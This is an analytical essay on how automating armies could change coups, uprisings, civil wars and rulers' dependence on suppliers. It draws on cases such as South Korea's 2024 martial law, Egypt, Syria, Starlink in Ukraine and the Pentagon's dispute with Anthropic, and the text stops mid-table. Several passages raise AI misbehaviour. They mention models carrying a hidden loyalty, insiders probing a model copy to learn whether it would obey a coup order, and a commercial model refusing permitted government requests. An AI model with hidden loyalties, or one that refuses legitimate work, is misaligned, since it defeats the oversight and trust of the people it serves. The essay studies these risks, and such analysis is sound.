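Once soldiers influence each other, a human army is hardly safer than one run by a single model, so the comparison between 5 and 30 percent overstates how much risk automation would add. The result also depends on how many units the plotters need. If five out of 20 are enough, an army whose soldiers decide independently is the most vulnerable, because a few units will nearly always agree to join. That matters less if the other 15 are willing to fight them. A small coup depends on the loyal units doing nothing, and a force run by a single lawful model would be quite likely to act together against it.

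The 0.3 is invented, and people could change it in very different ways for officers and for models. A government shapes its officers over decades through training, pay and promotion, and still can't be sure what a colonel will do. Inspectors could give a copy of a model thousands of test orders before anyone installed it. An insider with a copy could do the same and learn in advance how it would respond to a coup order, while a plotter who asks a colonel risks arrest. Soldiers can also change their minds on the spot, as some did in Seoul. A model might respond to new facts too, but 20 copies given the same facts would probably respond alike.

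### Why automation could make coups harder

Automation could protect against coups by reducing the number of people able to attempt one. In Ghana, Singh found that coups started at the top of the army, in the middle ranks and among ordinary soldiers who mutinied. Mutinies would disappear as machines replaced ordinary soldiers. A colonel would have fewer people to lead, and if his machines took orders only through the normal chain of command, he could not send them to take the capital on his own authority.

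Suppose an army has 20 commanders who could each start a coup, each has a 1 percent chance of trying in a given year, and half of all attempts succeed. The yearly chance of an attempt is about 18 percent, and the chance of a successful one is about 9 percent. If automation left only two such commanders but raised the success rate to 90 percent, the chance of a successful coup would fall to about 2 percent. It would return to 9 percent if each of the two became about five times as likely to try. They might, since a plot that needs fewer accomplices is easier to keep secret. If each accomplice has a 5 percent chance of informing, a plot with 100 accomplices stays secret less than 1 percent of the time, and a plot with five stays secret 77 percent of the time.

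Machines could also keep a complete record of the orders they received, which soldiers don't. An auditor could see that a general had tested an unusual order or changed who could command a unit, and catch a plot that would go unnoticed today. But the record can help stop a coup only if someone outside the plot reads it in time. Yoon's martial law lasted about six hours, so a log that an inspector read the following week would have helped prosecutors but come too late to help the Assembly.

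Developers could train systems to refuse orders that would help a coup. Such refusals might be more dependable than a soldier's, because a machine has no career or family to protect and doesn't fear ending up on the losing side. According to Singh, that fear makes officers abandon a government they would rather defend. If even a few units were known to resist regardless of who was winning, it would be harder to scare the rest of the army into joining a coup. This advantage could vanish if someone retrained the system, and armies may not want weapons that can refuse orders. Forethought accepts that people may be reluctant to trust AI with such judgements.

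Buying from several suppliers gives less protection than it appears to. In the table, a force split between two models is more vulnerable than a force with one, because each half is large enough to carry out the coup and the plotters have two chances to find a model that will obey. Five suppliers reduce the danger to 16 percent if the plotters need half of the force, but not if they need a quarter of it. Using several suppliers protects against a coup when no supplier's share is big enough to carry it out and the others would resist. This protection also fails if all the suppliers use the same developer's AI, because their models might share a flaw or a hidden loyalty.

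### Officers' plots and rulers' coups

Most of these protections depend on someone above the plotter wanting to stop the plot. If the plotter is a colonel or a general, the government wants to stop him, and it can read the records, lock him out of the machines and punish him. Automation would probably make coups by middle-ranking officers and ordinary soldiers rarer, but the few people left at the top of the chain of command would become more dangerous.

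A president who moves against parliament is in a better position. He already commands the troops, so he doesn't need secrecy to get hold of them. They may not carry out his order, but automation would remove that difficulty. The officials who read the records may work for him, and he may be able to replace the person who decides how the weapons treat an illegal order. Forethought thinks that some safeguards, such as contracts with AI companies and supervision by the legislature, would be hard for one leader to remove, and that many leaders would not try unless they had an easy chance.

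Forethought also points out that a leader needs more than soldiers. Civil servants can delay or refuse orders they think are illegitimate, or tell the press about them, but AI systems that replaced these officials might not. Forethought worries most about bodies that check the government, such as election commissions. Yoon's troops occupied South Korea's election commission the same night they went to the Assembly. A president might not need to send troops to the commission if loyal software already did its work.

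Executive coups could become easier before any army has autonomous weapons, because a ruler can pick a few remote operators for loyalty more easily than thousands of soldiers. Suppose a president replaces the 20 units with two crews that operate armed robots remotely. He needs both crews, and has picked them so carefully that each obeys with probability 0.8. The chance that both obey is 64 percent, more than twice the figure for the single AI model, even though people make every decision. Yoon had some success with a small force of guards in January 2025, when he used them to stop investigators from detaining him. A court later gave him a five-year sentence for this, according to KBS World's *Yoon Sentenced to Life in Prison for Spearheading Insurrection*. The guards only delayed his arrest, and he was in custody before the end of the month.

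## What would automated forces mean for uprisings, civil wars and citizens' influence?

A president who picked a few loyal crews to seize parliament could send the same crews against a crowd. Yoon's soldiers faced citizens for only a few hours, but an uprising can keep hundreds of thousands of people on the streets for weeks. The more often uprisings have succeeded because soldiers changed sides, the more protesters would lose if machines replaced the soldiers.

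### How often do uprisings succeed because soldiers refuse?

Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth gathered data on 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 for their 2008 article *Why Civil Resistance Works*. Nearly all of the campaigns aimed to change a government, end a foreign occupation or win independence for a region. A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its stated aim within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. By this measure, 53 percent of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones. Stephan and Chenoweth also recorded whether the security forces defected, counting only large-scale breakdowns in carrying out orders.

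They found that defections multiplied a nonviolent campaign's odds of success by 46, where odds are the ratio of successes to failures. If campaigns without defections succeeded once for every four failures, a 20 percent chance, campaigns with defections would succeed 46 times for every four failures, a 92 percent chance. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 94 campaigns. The book that followed in 2011, *Why Civil Resistance Works*, gives a smaller effect, a 60 percent rise in the probability of success, according to a review in E-International Relations. For violent campaigns, the 2008 article found no statistically significant effect.

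Security forces defected in only about 52 percent of successful nonviolent campaigns, so many succeeded without defections. In many of Europe's revolutions of 1989, civilians and officials abandoned the government even though the security forces had not. Campaigns like these could still succeed against automated forces if a government that lost its officials could no longer run the machines.

Defections may also cause fewer successes than they appear to. Singh found that officers tend to join whichever side they expect to win a coup, and soldiers facing a crowd have the same reason to do so. Some will have changed sides because the campaign was already winning. Stephan and Chenoweth's data describe each campaign only in its peak year, and they accept that the data can't establish what caused what. They had also expected nonviolent campaigns to produce more defections than violent ones, but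 found no significant difference.

Critics have focused on the comparison between nonviolent and violent campaigns. Alexei Anisin's *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance* (2020) added nineteenth-century and other cases missing from earlier work, and found a 48 percent success rate for nonviolent campaigns. A reply by defenders of this research, *Learning from criticisms of civil resistance*, accepts that he raised valuable points. Other researchers have rerun the comparison and found that the advantage of nonviolence depends on which campaigns the data include and on modest changes to the statistical model. These criticisms don't directly address defections. A more important problem here, which Stephan and Chenoweth admit, is that the data omit movements that governments crush so early that nobody records them. Machines that could break up every small protest would increase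 the number of unrecorded movements and prevent the crowds that make soldiers hesitate from forming.

Even without robots, governments were already getting better at surviving protests. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that fewer than 34 percent of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded since 2010.

Killing unarmed people can also seriously harm a government even when its soldiers obey. In November 1991 Indonesian troops fired on a funeral procession in occupied East Timor and killed more than 200 people. A British film-maker recorded the massacre, and broadcasters showed the footage around the world. The next year the US Congress cut funding for training Indonesian officers. East Timorese activists began working with Indonesians who opposed President Suharto, and after he fell in 1998 his successor, under heavy foreign pressure, allowed a referendum in which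 almost 80 percent voted for independence. Machines that fired on a funeral would probably provoke at least as much anger. But the film-maker had to be there to record the massacre, and a government using aerial drones instead of soldiers might find it easier to keep witnesses away.

### Why Egypt's army stood aside and Syria's core units fought

Two uprisings that began within weeks of each other in 2011 show how much the outcome depends on what an army expects to happen afterwards. Egyptians filled Cairo's Tahrir Square from 25 January. The police killed hundreds of protesters, but the army announced on 31 January that it would not use force against the people, and President Hosni Mubarak resigned on 11 February.

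The generals did not act mainly out of sympathy. According to *Assessing Insecurity after the Arab Spring*, the Supreme Council of the Armed Forces, the senior officers who took over, cut ties with Mubarak seemingly to protect its own political and economic interests. Foreign Affairs (2016) reports that the council shared some of the protesters' grievances, but that the security institutions also believed the uprising threatened the whole social and political order and that they had to rescue it. Sayigh (2012), in *Above the State*, found the council still struggling with elected officials for control of the country eighteen months later. In July 2013 the army removed the elected president, Mohamed Morsi. The defection that brought down Mubarak therefore gave citizens much less power than it seemed to at the time.

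In Syria, protests spread from March 2011 and the army fired on the protesters. Many conscripts deserted, and in July a group of officers who had defected announced a rebel force, the Free Syrian Army. The government kept units it distrusted in their barracks and relied on a few it trusted, including a division that President Bashar al-Assad's brother commanded. Like the Assads, most senior officers belonged to the Alawite minority and had good reason to fear what a new government would do to them.

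Jack Paine (2022) explains the difference between such cases in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*. He argues that the greater danger to a dictator from a capable army is disloyalty during an uprising, when it may fail to defend him, rather than a coup, which most theories treat as the main danger. A competent army often survives a change of regime intact, so its officers have little reason to save the ruler. They will fight for him only if the movement is so radical that it threatens everyone at the top.

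Invented numbers can illustrate the argument. Suppose the generals value their position at 10. If they order their troops to fire, they have an 80 percent chance of saving the regime and lose everything if they fail. Mutinies, shame and the risk of a trial subtract 3, so firing is worth 0.8 × 10 − 3 = 5. If they have a 70 percent chance of keeping their position under new rulers, standing aside is worth 7, so they stand aside, as in Egypt. If that chance is only 20 percent, standing aside is worth 2 and they fire, as in Syria. Now suppose machines that don't mutiny replace the troops, which raises the chance of success to 95 percent and lowers the deduction to 0.5. Firing is then worth 9, so the generals in the Egyptian case also fire, because standing aside is still worth only 7.

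In this example, automation changes the outcome, but the same people make the decision. If the generals had little to do with the machines, the ruler might instead cut them out of the decision altogether. Either way, people with a future under the next government would still be running the machines, whether officers, engineers or company executives. Paine's argument applies to them as well. If they expected to keep their jobs under that government, they might switch the machines off or be slow to repair them.

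### Would a ruler still need supporters?

Even the harshest rulers have had to keep some people content. Political scientists call the people whose support keeps a ruler in power the winning coalition, and rulers reward them with money, jobs and status. Soldiers and police need large rewards, because they can hurt the ruler if he stops rewarding them. Human enforcers also take bribes, envy each other and change their minds. If machines could watch and punish people instead, using face recognition and records of what everyone does online, the ruler could stop rewarding the enforcers. He might also frighten the rest of his coalition into supporting him, and then he would not have to reward anyone.

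The obvious objection, which Forethought raised about coups, is that a leader needs more than soldiers. Somebody has to collect taxes, run the ports, treat the sick and keep the electricity on, and those people will want something in return. A ruler could threaten them, but it is hard to get good work out of frightened engineers, and a machine that punishes people can't detect whether an official is doing a difficult job badly on purpose. So the strong version of the argument depends on AI that does most of the work of government and the economy as well as policing, and no such AI exists.

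A weaker version needs much less. East Germany's secret police employed about 91,000 people full time in 1989, roughly one for every 180 citizens. Many of them did work that software can now help with, such as reading letters and listening to telephone calls. Machines could also help with riot control. If unarmed operators steered robots from a few buildings where every action left a digital record, and one armed loyalist could supervise 20 operators, then 50 loyalists could control 1,000 operators. Those operators could steer 1,000 robots, or 5,000 if each could manage five. The ruler would have to keep the loyalists satisfied, but could use fear to make the operators obey.

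Remote operators would also be safer than riot police, so they would have less reason to panic and shoot. Robots that used tear gas or nets could clear a square without killing anyone, leaving the movement with no deaths to rally around. This might be the more likely danger for protesters in a fairly moderate state, because it requires neither autonomous weapons nor a ruler willing to massacre people. But to push back a crowd without badly injuring people, robots would need a skill in physically handling people that machines lack, as the limits on Yoon's options showed.

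A ruler's loyalists would not be enough to put down an uprising if officials lost their nerve. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, where the East German authorities had assembled well-drilled police and troops. Local party officials joined a public appeal for calm, clear orders from Berlin never came, and the forces held back because nobody above them would take responsibility for a massacre. Automation would leave the decision whether to use force with the few people at the top.

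Syria's war suggests how a small loyal force fails. Assad's trusted units could fight anywhere but could not hold everything they took, and he came to depend on Lebanese and Iranian-backed fighters and, from September 2015, on Russian air power. When rebels launched an offensive in the north in late November 2024, Russia and Iran gave much less help than before, badly paid conscripts abandoned their positions, and Damascus fell on 8 December. Machines guarding roads and checkpoints would have filled the gap the conscripts left, so a ruler with a loyal core and an unreliable army would probably gain the most from them.

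### Would automated governments face fewer rebellions?

When protest fails, some people take up arms, and machines could make that harder or easier. A government with tireless surveillance drones and robots that don't desert might find rebels before they could organise, so few people would try. But cheap drones could also let rebels attack from the air, which only governments used to be able to do. Three recent civil wars provide a test, although only of remotely operated drones. The table shows who gained ground in each war and what besides drones could explain it.

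| War and period | Side that gained | New drones on that side | Other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia, June to November 2021 | Tigrayan forces | None that mattered | Experienced officers, many volunteers, captured weapons |
| Ethiopia, December 2021 | Government | Chinese, Iranian and Turkish armed drones | Mass recruitment; Tigrayan supply lines had grown very long |
| Myanmar, October 2023 to August 2024 | Rebel alliance | Civilian drones adapted to drop bombs | Surprise, and three rebel armies acting together |
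| Myanmar, 2025 | Government | Chinese and Russian drones | Conscription, and Chinese pressure on the rebels |
| Sudan, March 2024 to March 2025 | Army | Iranian, then Turkish drones | New recruits and allied militias |
| Sudan, October 2025, in Darfur | Rapid Support Forces | Chinese-made long-range drones | A siege of about 18 months |

Ethiopia is the best example of drones helping a government against rebels. War broke out in the northern region of Tigray in November 2020, and federal troops took the regional capital, Mekelle, within weeks. Tigrayan leaders said drones from the United Arab Emirates had helped, but outsiders could not confirm this. The Tigrayans retook Mekelle in June 2021 and by November had come within about 200 kilometres of Addis Ababa. The government then used its new drones to attack the vehicles supplying them along a few roads, and by late December the Tigrayans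 had withdrawn to their own region. A peace agreement followed in November 2022, but only after the government and its Eritrean allies launched another offensive with huge numbers of infantry. The drones also did not deter militias in the neighbouring Amhara region from going to war with the same government in 2023.

Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021 and shot protesters. Its soldiers mostly obeyed, which shows that a government can already get soldiers to fire on crowds if it keeps them isolated enough. Resistance groups adapted drones made for farmers and photographers and used them to drop explosives on outposts. In October 2023 three ethnic armies launched a joint offensive near the Chinese border, and the following August they captured the army's regional headquarters at Lashio. The army bought jammers and more and better drones, but it still needed tens of thousands of new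 soldiers. In 2024 it began conscription, with plans to draft about 5,000 people a month. China, which directly or indirectly supplied equipment to both sides, closed border crossings and pressed the rebels to stop. The rebels handed Lashio back in April 2025, and the army retook several towns that year.

In Sudan, the army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF) have been at war since April 2023. Iranian drones helped the army retake part of Omdurman, across the Nile from the capital, Khartoum, in March 2024, and a year later it recaptured the presidential palace in Khartoum. The RSF obtained drones that could cross the country, and from May 2025 it used them to hit Port Sudan, the army's wartime seat of government. Researchers traced much of the RSF's equipment to the United Arab Emirates, which denies supplying it. In October 2025 the RSF captured El Fasher, the army's last stronghold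 in Darfur.

Drones seem to have helped whichever side had most recently got better ones, and governments could buy the larger models more easily because foreign states would sell to them. Neither expectation fits the evidence well. Rebels with civilian drones won battles until their enemy caught up, while governments with armed drones regained territory, but we know of no rebellion they prevented. We could have missed some, because a rebellion that drones deterred would not appear in any list of wars.

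Machines may also make a government's enemies harder to find. In *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), Lyall and Wilson studied 286 insurgencies from 1800 to 2005, compared two American divisions in Iraq, and found that armies became less able to defeat insurgents as they relied more on vehicles. Soldiers on foot buy food from villagers, learn who is related to whom and hear who has arrived. Those in armoured vehicles hear much less, so they punish the wrong people and push them towards the insurgents. Robot patrols would probably do even worse. Cameras and intercepted calls could make up for some of the lost information, but the study's data end before governments had either on today's scale.

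An automated army might also have fewer people to call on in an emergency. A government can order an artillery crew to guard the palace gates, but it can't give that job to an automated air-defence system.

### Weakening the army to prevent a coup

Coup-proofing measures, such as rival forces and loyalty-based promotion, can leave a country open to rebellion. *Coup-proofing and civil war* (Sudduth, 2016) reviews research on this trade-off. Rival forces that don't train together struggle to coordinate in battle. Iraq's prime minister Nouri al-Maliki built up the Interior Ministry's forces against the army and promoted soldiers for personal loyalty, and scholars blame this for the army's poor performance against Islamic State in 2014. Sudduth also cites Jonathan Powell's study of 49 African states from 1970 to 2000, which found that civil war was more likely to break out where rulers had divided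 their forces more. Sudan followed this pattern after its ruler Omar al-Bashir turned tribal militias into the RSF in 2013, partly as a counterweight to the army. Both forces helped to depose him in 2019 after months of protests, and they went to war with each other in 2023.

If machines fought well without ambitious officers, a ruler might escape the trade-off between coups and rebellions, which would make the state much more stable. But part of the problem would remain. In another study that Sudduth reviews, Philip Roessler found that sub-Saharan African rulers who excluded rival ethnic groups from government faced fewer coups and more rebellions. The excluded groups had reasons to rebel and former insiders to lead them, and the government lost the local go-betweens who used to tell it what was happening. Robots could replace the fighting ability that such a government gives up, but they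 would not replace the go-betweens or remove the grievances.

Coup-proofing can also produce the defections that rulers fear. Tunisia's president Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali kept his army small and poorly funded and favoured the police, so the army had little to lose by abandoning him in January 2011. A ruler who gave all the money and prestige to a drone force might see the remaining infantry defect for the same reason.

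The evidence is mixed. Braithwaite and Sudduth found that purges of officers in autocracies made civil war less likely to recur, perhaps because a ruler who can remove powerful men looks strong. Bell and Sudduth found that coup attempts are more common during civil wars but succeed less often than in peacetime. So if automated forces shortened civil wars, they could also reduce coup attempts.

Whether more stable governments would be a good thing depends on the government. Some rebellions make life worse for nearly everyone, and armed groups in flawed democracies such as India, Nigeria and the Philippines have killed a great many people. Machines also wouldn't rape, loot or take revenge, as some soldiers do, and much of the cruelty in massacres goes beyond what any government ordered. But the governments that face the most unrest tend to be abusive, while poor but decent governments might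 not be able to afford the machines, and liberal states would be under political pressure not to use them at home. So most of the extra stability would probably go to regimes that people have good reason to want to remove. A rule against targeting the country's own citizens would help most where a court or parliament could enforce it, but the danger is smallest in those countries.

### Did mass armies win people the vote?

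Citizens also influence their rulers without rebelling, and they may have gained that influence because rulers needed them as soldiers. When Sweden adopted conscription in 1901, campaigners for the vote used the slogan "one man, one gun, one vote", and nearly all men got the vote in 1909. Britain's electorate grew from about 8 million to 21 million in 1918, partly because it was hard to deny a vote to men who had fought in the trenches. During the Vietnam War, the United States lowered the voting age from 21 to 18 on the argument that people old enough to fight were old enough to vote.

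The best evidence concerns taxes. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage collected income and inheritance tax rates for 20 countries over two centuries for their book *Taxing the Rich* (2016). Before 1914 top rates were low almost everywhere, including in democracies. The countries that then fought with mass armies raised them far more than those that did not. In the United States the top rate of income tax rose from 7 percent in 1915 to 77 percent in 1918. Scheve and Stasavage argue that if the state conscripts poor men's labour while factory owners profit from the war, people demand, as a matter of fairness, that it conscript wealth too. Countries at war also needed money, but that doesn't explain why so much of the increase fell on the rich, since a government can raise money from everyone.

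*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014) uses data on 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000 to study why mass armies appeared. Railways made it possible to move and feed millions of soldiers, and armies grew. In the late twentieth century, missiles and precision bombs made mass armies less useful by letting states deliver explosives from a distance. On this account, rulers came to need huge numbers of ordinary men because of railways, and newer weapons were ending that need long before AI.

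For the vote, the thesis has awkward counterexamples:

- The Soviet Union and Nazi Germany raised some of the largest armies in history and gave their people no real say. North Korea conscripts men for many years and does the same.
- Black Americans fought in both world wars, and most of those in the South could not vote until 1965.
- New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, when none of them served as soldiers.
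- Sweden built one of the world's most generous welfare states without having fought a war since 1814.

Mass service seems to have strengthened demands that people were already able to make. Having fought gave people a powerful argument if they could organise, strike and publish, but otherwise the state took their service and gave nothing in return. Losing that argument is therefore less alarming for established democracies, but this does little to reassure people living elsewhere.

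### Have small armies already tested the idea?

Citizens' influence does not seem to depend on their usefulness as soldiers, since it has survived a large fall in military service. About 12 million Americans were in uniform in 1945, or more than 8 percent of the population. In 2025 there were 1.3 million, or about 0.4 percent. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960, the United States in 1973 and Germany in 2011. Nobody lost the vote as a result, and spending on pensions and health care in these countries has grown.

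Taxes on the rich fell, as Scheve and Stasavage's argument would predict. The top rate of income tax dropped from 70 percent in 1973 to 28 percent in 1988 in the United States, and from 83 percent in 1979 to 40 percent in 1988 in Britain. But governments were also worried about slow growth and capital moving abroad, so the timing is only weak evidence for their argument.

The end of conscription is only a partial test of what full automation would do. A professional army still consists of citizens who can refuse to fire on other citizens, and a government can bring conscription back, as Sweden did in 2017 after seven years without it. The economy also still needed nearly everyone's work. Full automation would remove all three at once, which has never happened in any country.

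### Rulers who don't need taxpayers

Taxes give citizens influence over rulers, much as military service does. A government that depends on taxes from wages has a reason to keep people productive, and people who pay have a reason to ask what they get. Oil-rich states are the nearest comparison to a government that can do without taxpayers. Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. He suggested that rulers with oil money can keep taxes low, buy support and pay for large security forces. Some Gulf monarchies charge their citizens no income tax and let them elect few of the people who govern them.

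Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo dispute the oil argument in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They followed nations over much longer periods and found that countries generally did not become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. Many oil states may have been undemocratic for reasons older than the oil. Norway, which gave all adults the vote by 1913 and found its large oil fields in 1969, has stayed democratic and saves much of the revenue for its citizens. Automated industry might likewise leave strong democracies mostly intact while helping rulers elsewhere resist pressure to democratize.

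Automated industry would weaken citizens more than oil does, because an oil state still needs people to run the rest of its economy, and a strike can hurt it. Suppose a government spends 100 a year and gets 70 of that from taxes on people's work. A strike that stopped half of all work for a year would cost it 35. If automated factories supplied 90 of the 100 and taxes on work only 10, the same strike would cost it 5. The factories' owners would gain the influence that the strikers had lost, unless the government owned the factories itself.

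Iran shows how much such a strike could once do, even in a country that depended on oil revenue. In the autumn of 1978, its oil workers walked out during the protests against the Shah, and by the end of the year production had fallen from nearly six million barrels a day to less than two million. The Shah had a large, well-equipped army and sent soldiers into the oil fields, but they could not do the workers' jobs. He left the country in January 1979, and in February the army declared itself neutral. If machines had done the work of both the oil workers and the soldiers, the Shah would still have had oil money to pay for his forces, and those forces could not have declared themselves neutral.

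## Can rulers and commanders depend on automated forces?

The Shah's army declared itself neutral during the revolution. Automated forces would not have done that, but other people could have stopped them working. The Shah had bought much of his best equipment from the United States, including 79 F-14 fighters. After the revolution the United States stopped supplying spare parts, and Iran had to strip some of the jets to keep others flying. A ruler who replaces soldiers with machines depends less on soldiers and more on whoever supplies the machines, satellites and software. The machines also have to keep working while an enemy tries to break them. Automation weakens a ruler if these new dependences are worse than the old dependence on soldiers.

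### A supplier who can switch off the service

A supplier has most power when a refusal takes effect at once and the customer can't go elsewhere. Ukraine depended in this way on Starlink, which belongs to Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Reuters (2025) reported that around 30 September 2022 Musk ordered his staff to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, where Ukrainian troops were advancing. Three people familiar with the order said that staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Surveillance drones lost their connection and long-range artillery struggled to hit its targets. A Ukrainian military official blamed the outage for the failure to surround Russian troops at Beryslav, though Ukraine later retook the town.

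SpaceX called the report "inaccurate" without specifying any errors, and Musk had written a few months earlier that the company would never do such a thing. The evidence for the order comes from unnamed people, and Reuters could not establish exactly when he gave it or how long the outage lasted. One Ukrainian signals specialist remembered it lasting several hours, and a drone expert several days. The better-known Crimea story concerns a separate incident, in which Musk says he turned down a Ukrainian request to provide coverage there for an attack on Russian ships. His biographer Walter Isaacson has conceded that his own account of a shutdown was flawed.

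SpaceX can restrict how an army uses Starlink. Its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said in February 2023 that the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using the service for drone attacks. If Reuters' sources are right, one executive and a few engineers in California interrupted part of a Ukrainian offensive. To do the same, a Ukrainian general would have needed many officers to cooperate.

Ukraine had little leverage over SpaceX because no other service could replace Starlink and foreign governments paid for much of it. Poland bought about half of Ukraine's 50,000 terminals and pays the subscriptions, and in 2023 the Pentagon agreed to pay for coverage too. Kyiv therefore tried to win Musk over. It still needs his goodwill, because Starlink doesn't operate over Russia and President Zelensky wants him to change that so long-range drones can use it there, according to PBS News.

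SpaceX gained power from Ukraine's dependence on Starlink, and so, probably, did the American government, which regulates the company and is one of its largest customers. Ukraine was still much better off with Starlink than without it. Depending on a supplier can limit what a state does with its army and still make that army far stronger.

### A supplier who sets conditions

Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, had much less power over its customer. This account relies mainly on the undisputed facts that Judge Rita Lin set out in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself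 the Department of War, asked for a contract that allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Hegseth objected that a company would hold a veto over military decisions, which belong to elected leaders and their appointees. Anthropic agreed that operational decisions were the military's and said it wanted only the two exceptions. It also said that today's most advanced AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and offered to help improve it.

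At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He threatened otherwise to label it a supply-chain risk, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The company refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk label. The department then gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude from their systems.

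The limits on military use existed only in the contract. Unlike SpaceX, Anthropic could not shut its system down once the department had a copy of Claude, nor could it alter that copy or see what users asked it. A new version had to replace the old one completely, and the department and its cloud providers tested each version before approving it.

The appeals judges in Washington who later sided with the department looked at the next version instead. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" the company might design Claude to refuse work the contract allowed, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). A supplier can influence a model through training, even if it can't reach the copies it has delivered. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease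 Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. But the company's lawyer told the court that the limit on autonomous warfare could not yet be built into the model, according to Courthouse News.

The courts have disagreed about the label. In August 2026 Judge Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. She doubted that officials feared sabotage, because Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security days before he called it a risk. In September the Washington appeals court upheld a parallel label by two votes to one, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). That label rests on a different statute, as Anthropic (2026) had noted in its brief, and the majority held that the statute did not require a bad motive. Judge Karen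 LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think a contractor that openly enforced its restrictions was the kind of risk the law covered.

The Pentagon may therefore keep removing Claude and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, though the September ruling does not bar other agencies from using it. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the judges would grant a rehearing.

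Whatever the courts decide, the department had the stronger position. Hegseth said he had many other vendors to choose from, and Judge Lin accepted that he was free to use them. The government could also threaten Anthropic's other business, which Ukraine could not do to SpaceX. But the department needed months to remove Claude, an official was still negotiating with Anthropic the day after the formal designation, and in April news reports described government agencies starting to use the company's newer model, Mythos. If Anthropic had been the only company with such a model, Hegseth would have had a much harder choice.

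A ruler can usually coerce a domestic supplier if other suppliers will do the work. A company's contract is therefore a poor safeguard against abuse by its own government, because a rival can accept the terms the company refused. A law could bind all suppliers at once.

### Parts and updates from abroad

A foreign government can put pressure on an army by withholding parts, but this usually takes longer to work than cutting off a service. Iran, for example, kept some of its F-14s flying for decades. A force that lost 10 percent of its robots each month and couldn't replace them would have 53 percent left after six months and 28 percent after a year. If it lost half each month, as it might in heavy fighting, it would have about 12 percent left after three months. Small drones last for only one attack, so an army that relied on them could run out within weeks unless it had a large stockpile.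 China would gain the most power over such an army because it makes most of the motors and batteries.

Software also goes out of date, so a force cut off from updates would soon fall behind its enemy. But updates are risky too, because each one gives the supplier, or a hacker who has broken into the supplier's systems, a chance to change every machine.

Automation would make dependence on foreign suppliers more common, but human armies can already depend on them just as heavily. The Afghan air force relied on American contractors to maintain its aircraft. The US Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction concluded that the decision to withdraw American troops and contractors was the most important factor in the collapse of the Afghan forces in August 2021.

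### What an enemy can attack

In *The Capability/Vulnerability Paradox and Military Revolutions* (2019), the American political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider described how enemies can exploit an army's dependence on technology. A new technology makes an army more capable, so the army reorganises around it and comes to depend on whatever the technology needs, such as data links or satellites. If that resource is scarce or exposed, an enemy can do more damage by attacking it than by fighting the army. Schneider argues that this can encourage both sides to strike first, because the weaker side can cripple a stronger opponent with an early attack and the stronger side has reason to use its advantage before losing it.

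In the Second World War, the Allies weakened the German air force by attacking its fuel supply. Germany built more aircraft in 1944 than in any earlier year, but Allied bombers attacked its synthetic fuel plants, whose output of aviation fuel fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 tons in September, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey. New fighters were of little use without fuel or trained pilots. Infantry also need supplies, but soldiers who lose their radios and trucks can still hold a trench for a while, which a robot with a flat battery can't do.

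An automated force offers several targets of this kind, including power supplies, factories, satellites and the computers that direct it. Russia has already treated communications satellites as targets. Western officials said Russia carried out a large cyberattack on another satellite operator early in the war, though Russia denies this. In September 2022, Russia warned the United Nations that commercial satellites might become legitimate targets. Musk has said SpaceX spends significant resources resisting Russian jamming.

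Starlink has survived partly because no single satellite is worth destroying. It had more than 7,900 in orbit by July 2025, about two-thirds of all active satellites. Schneider's argument is therefore strongest where the owner can't spread out the resource. A state with one large data centre for its military AI would be more exposed than one with many small computers on board its machines.

Putting the computers on board also protects a force from jamming, because its drones can fly on after the enemy cuts the connection. But the commander may then be unable to call them back, even if the attack has become a mistake. Jamming can thus shift power from the commander to the enemy, or to the people who wrote the software.

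### The same error in every machine

In February 1991 an American Patriot battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The US General Accounting Office traced the failure to the software's timekeeping. A tiny rounding error grew while the system stayed on. After 100 hours it had reached about a third of a second, so the radar looked for the missile in the wrong place. Any battery with that software would have made the same mistake after running that long. A thousand tired gunners would also make errors, but different ones at different times, and some would notice the others' mistakes.

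In July 2025, a software failure took Starlink down around the world for several hours. A Ukrainian commander reported that it was down along the entire front and that it came back two and a half hours later. Starlink's thousands of satellites make it hard to destroy with missiles, but they did not protect it from this failure because they all belong to one network that runs on one company's software.

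Suppose that on an average day 1 percent of a force's machines are out of action because of software faults. If each machine failed independently, a force of 1,000 would have about ten out of action on a typical day, which would barely weaken it. If they all ran the same software and failed together, the force would work normally on most days, but one day in a hundred all of it would stop. The table compares this single-software force with one that divides its machines equally among several systems, assuming the systems fail independently.

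| Software in the force | At least half of the machines stop | All of them stop |
|---|---|---|
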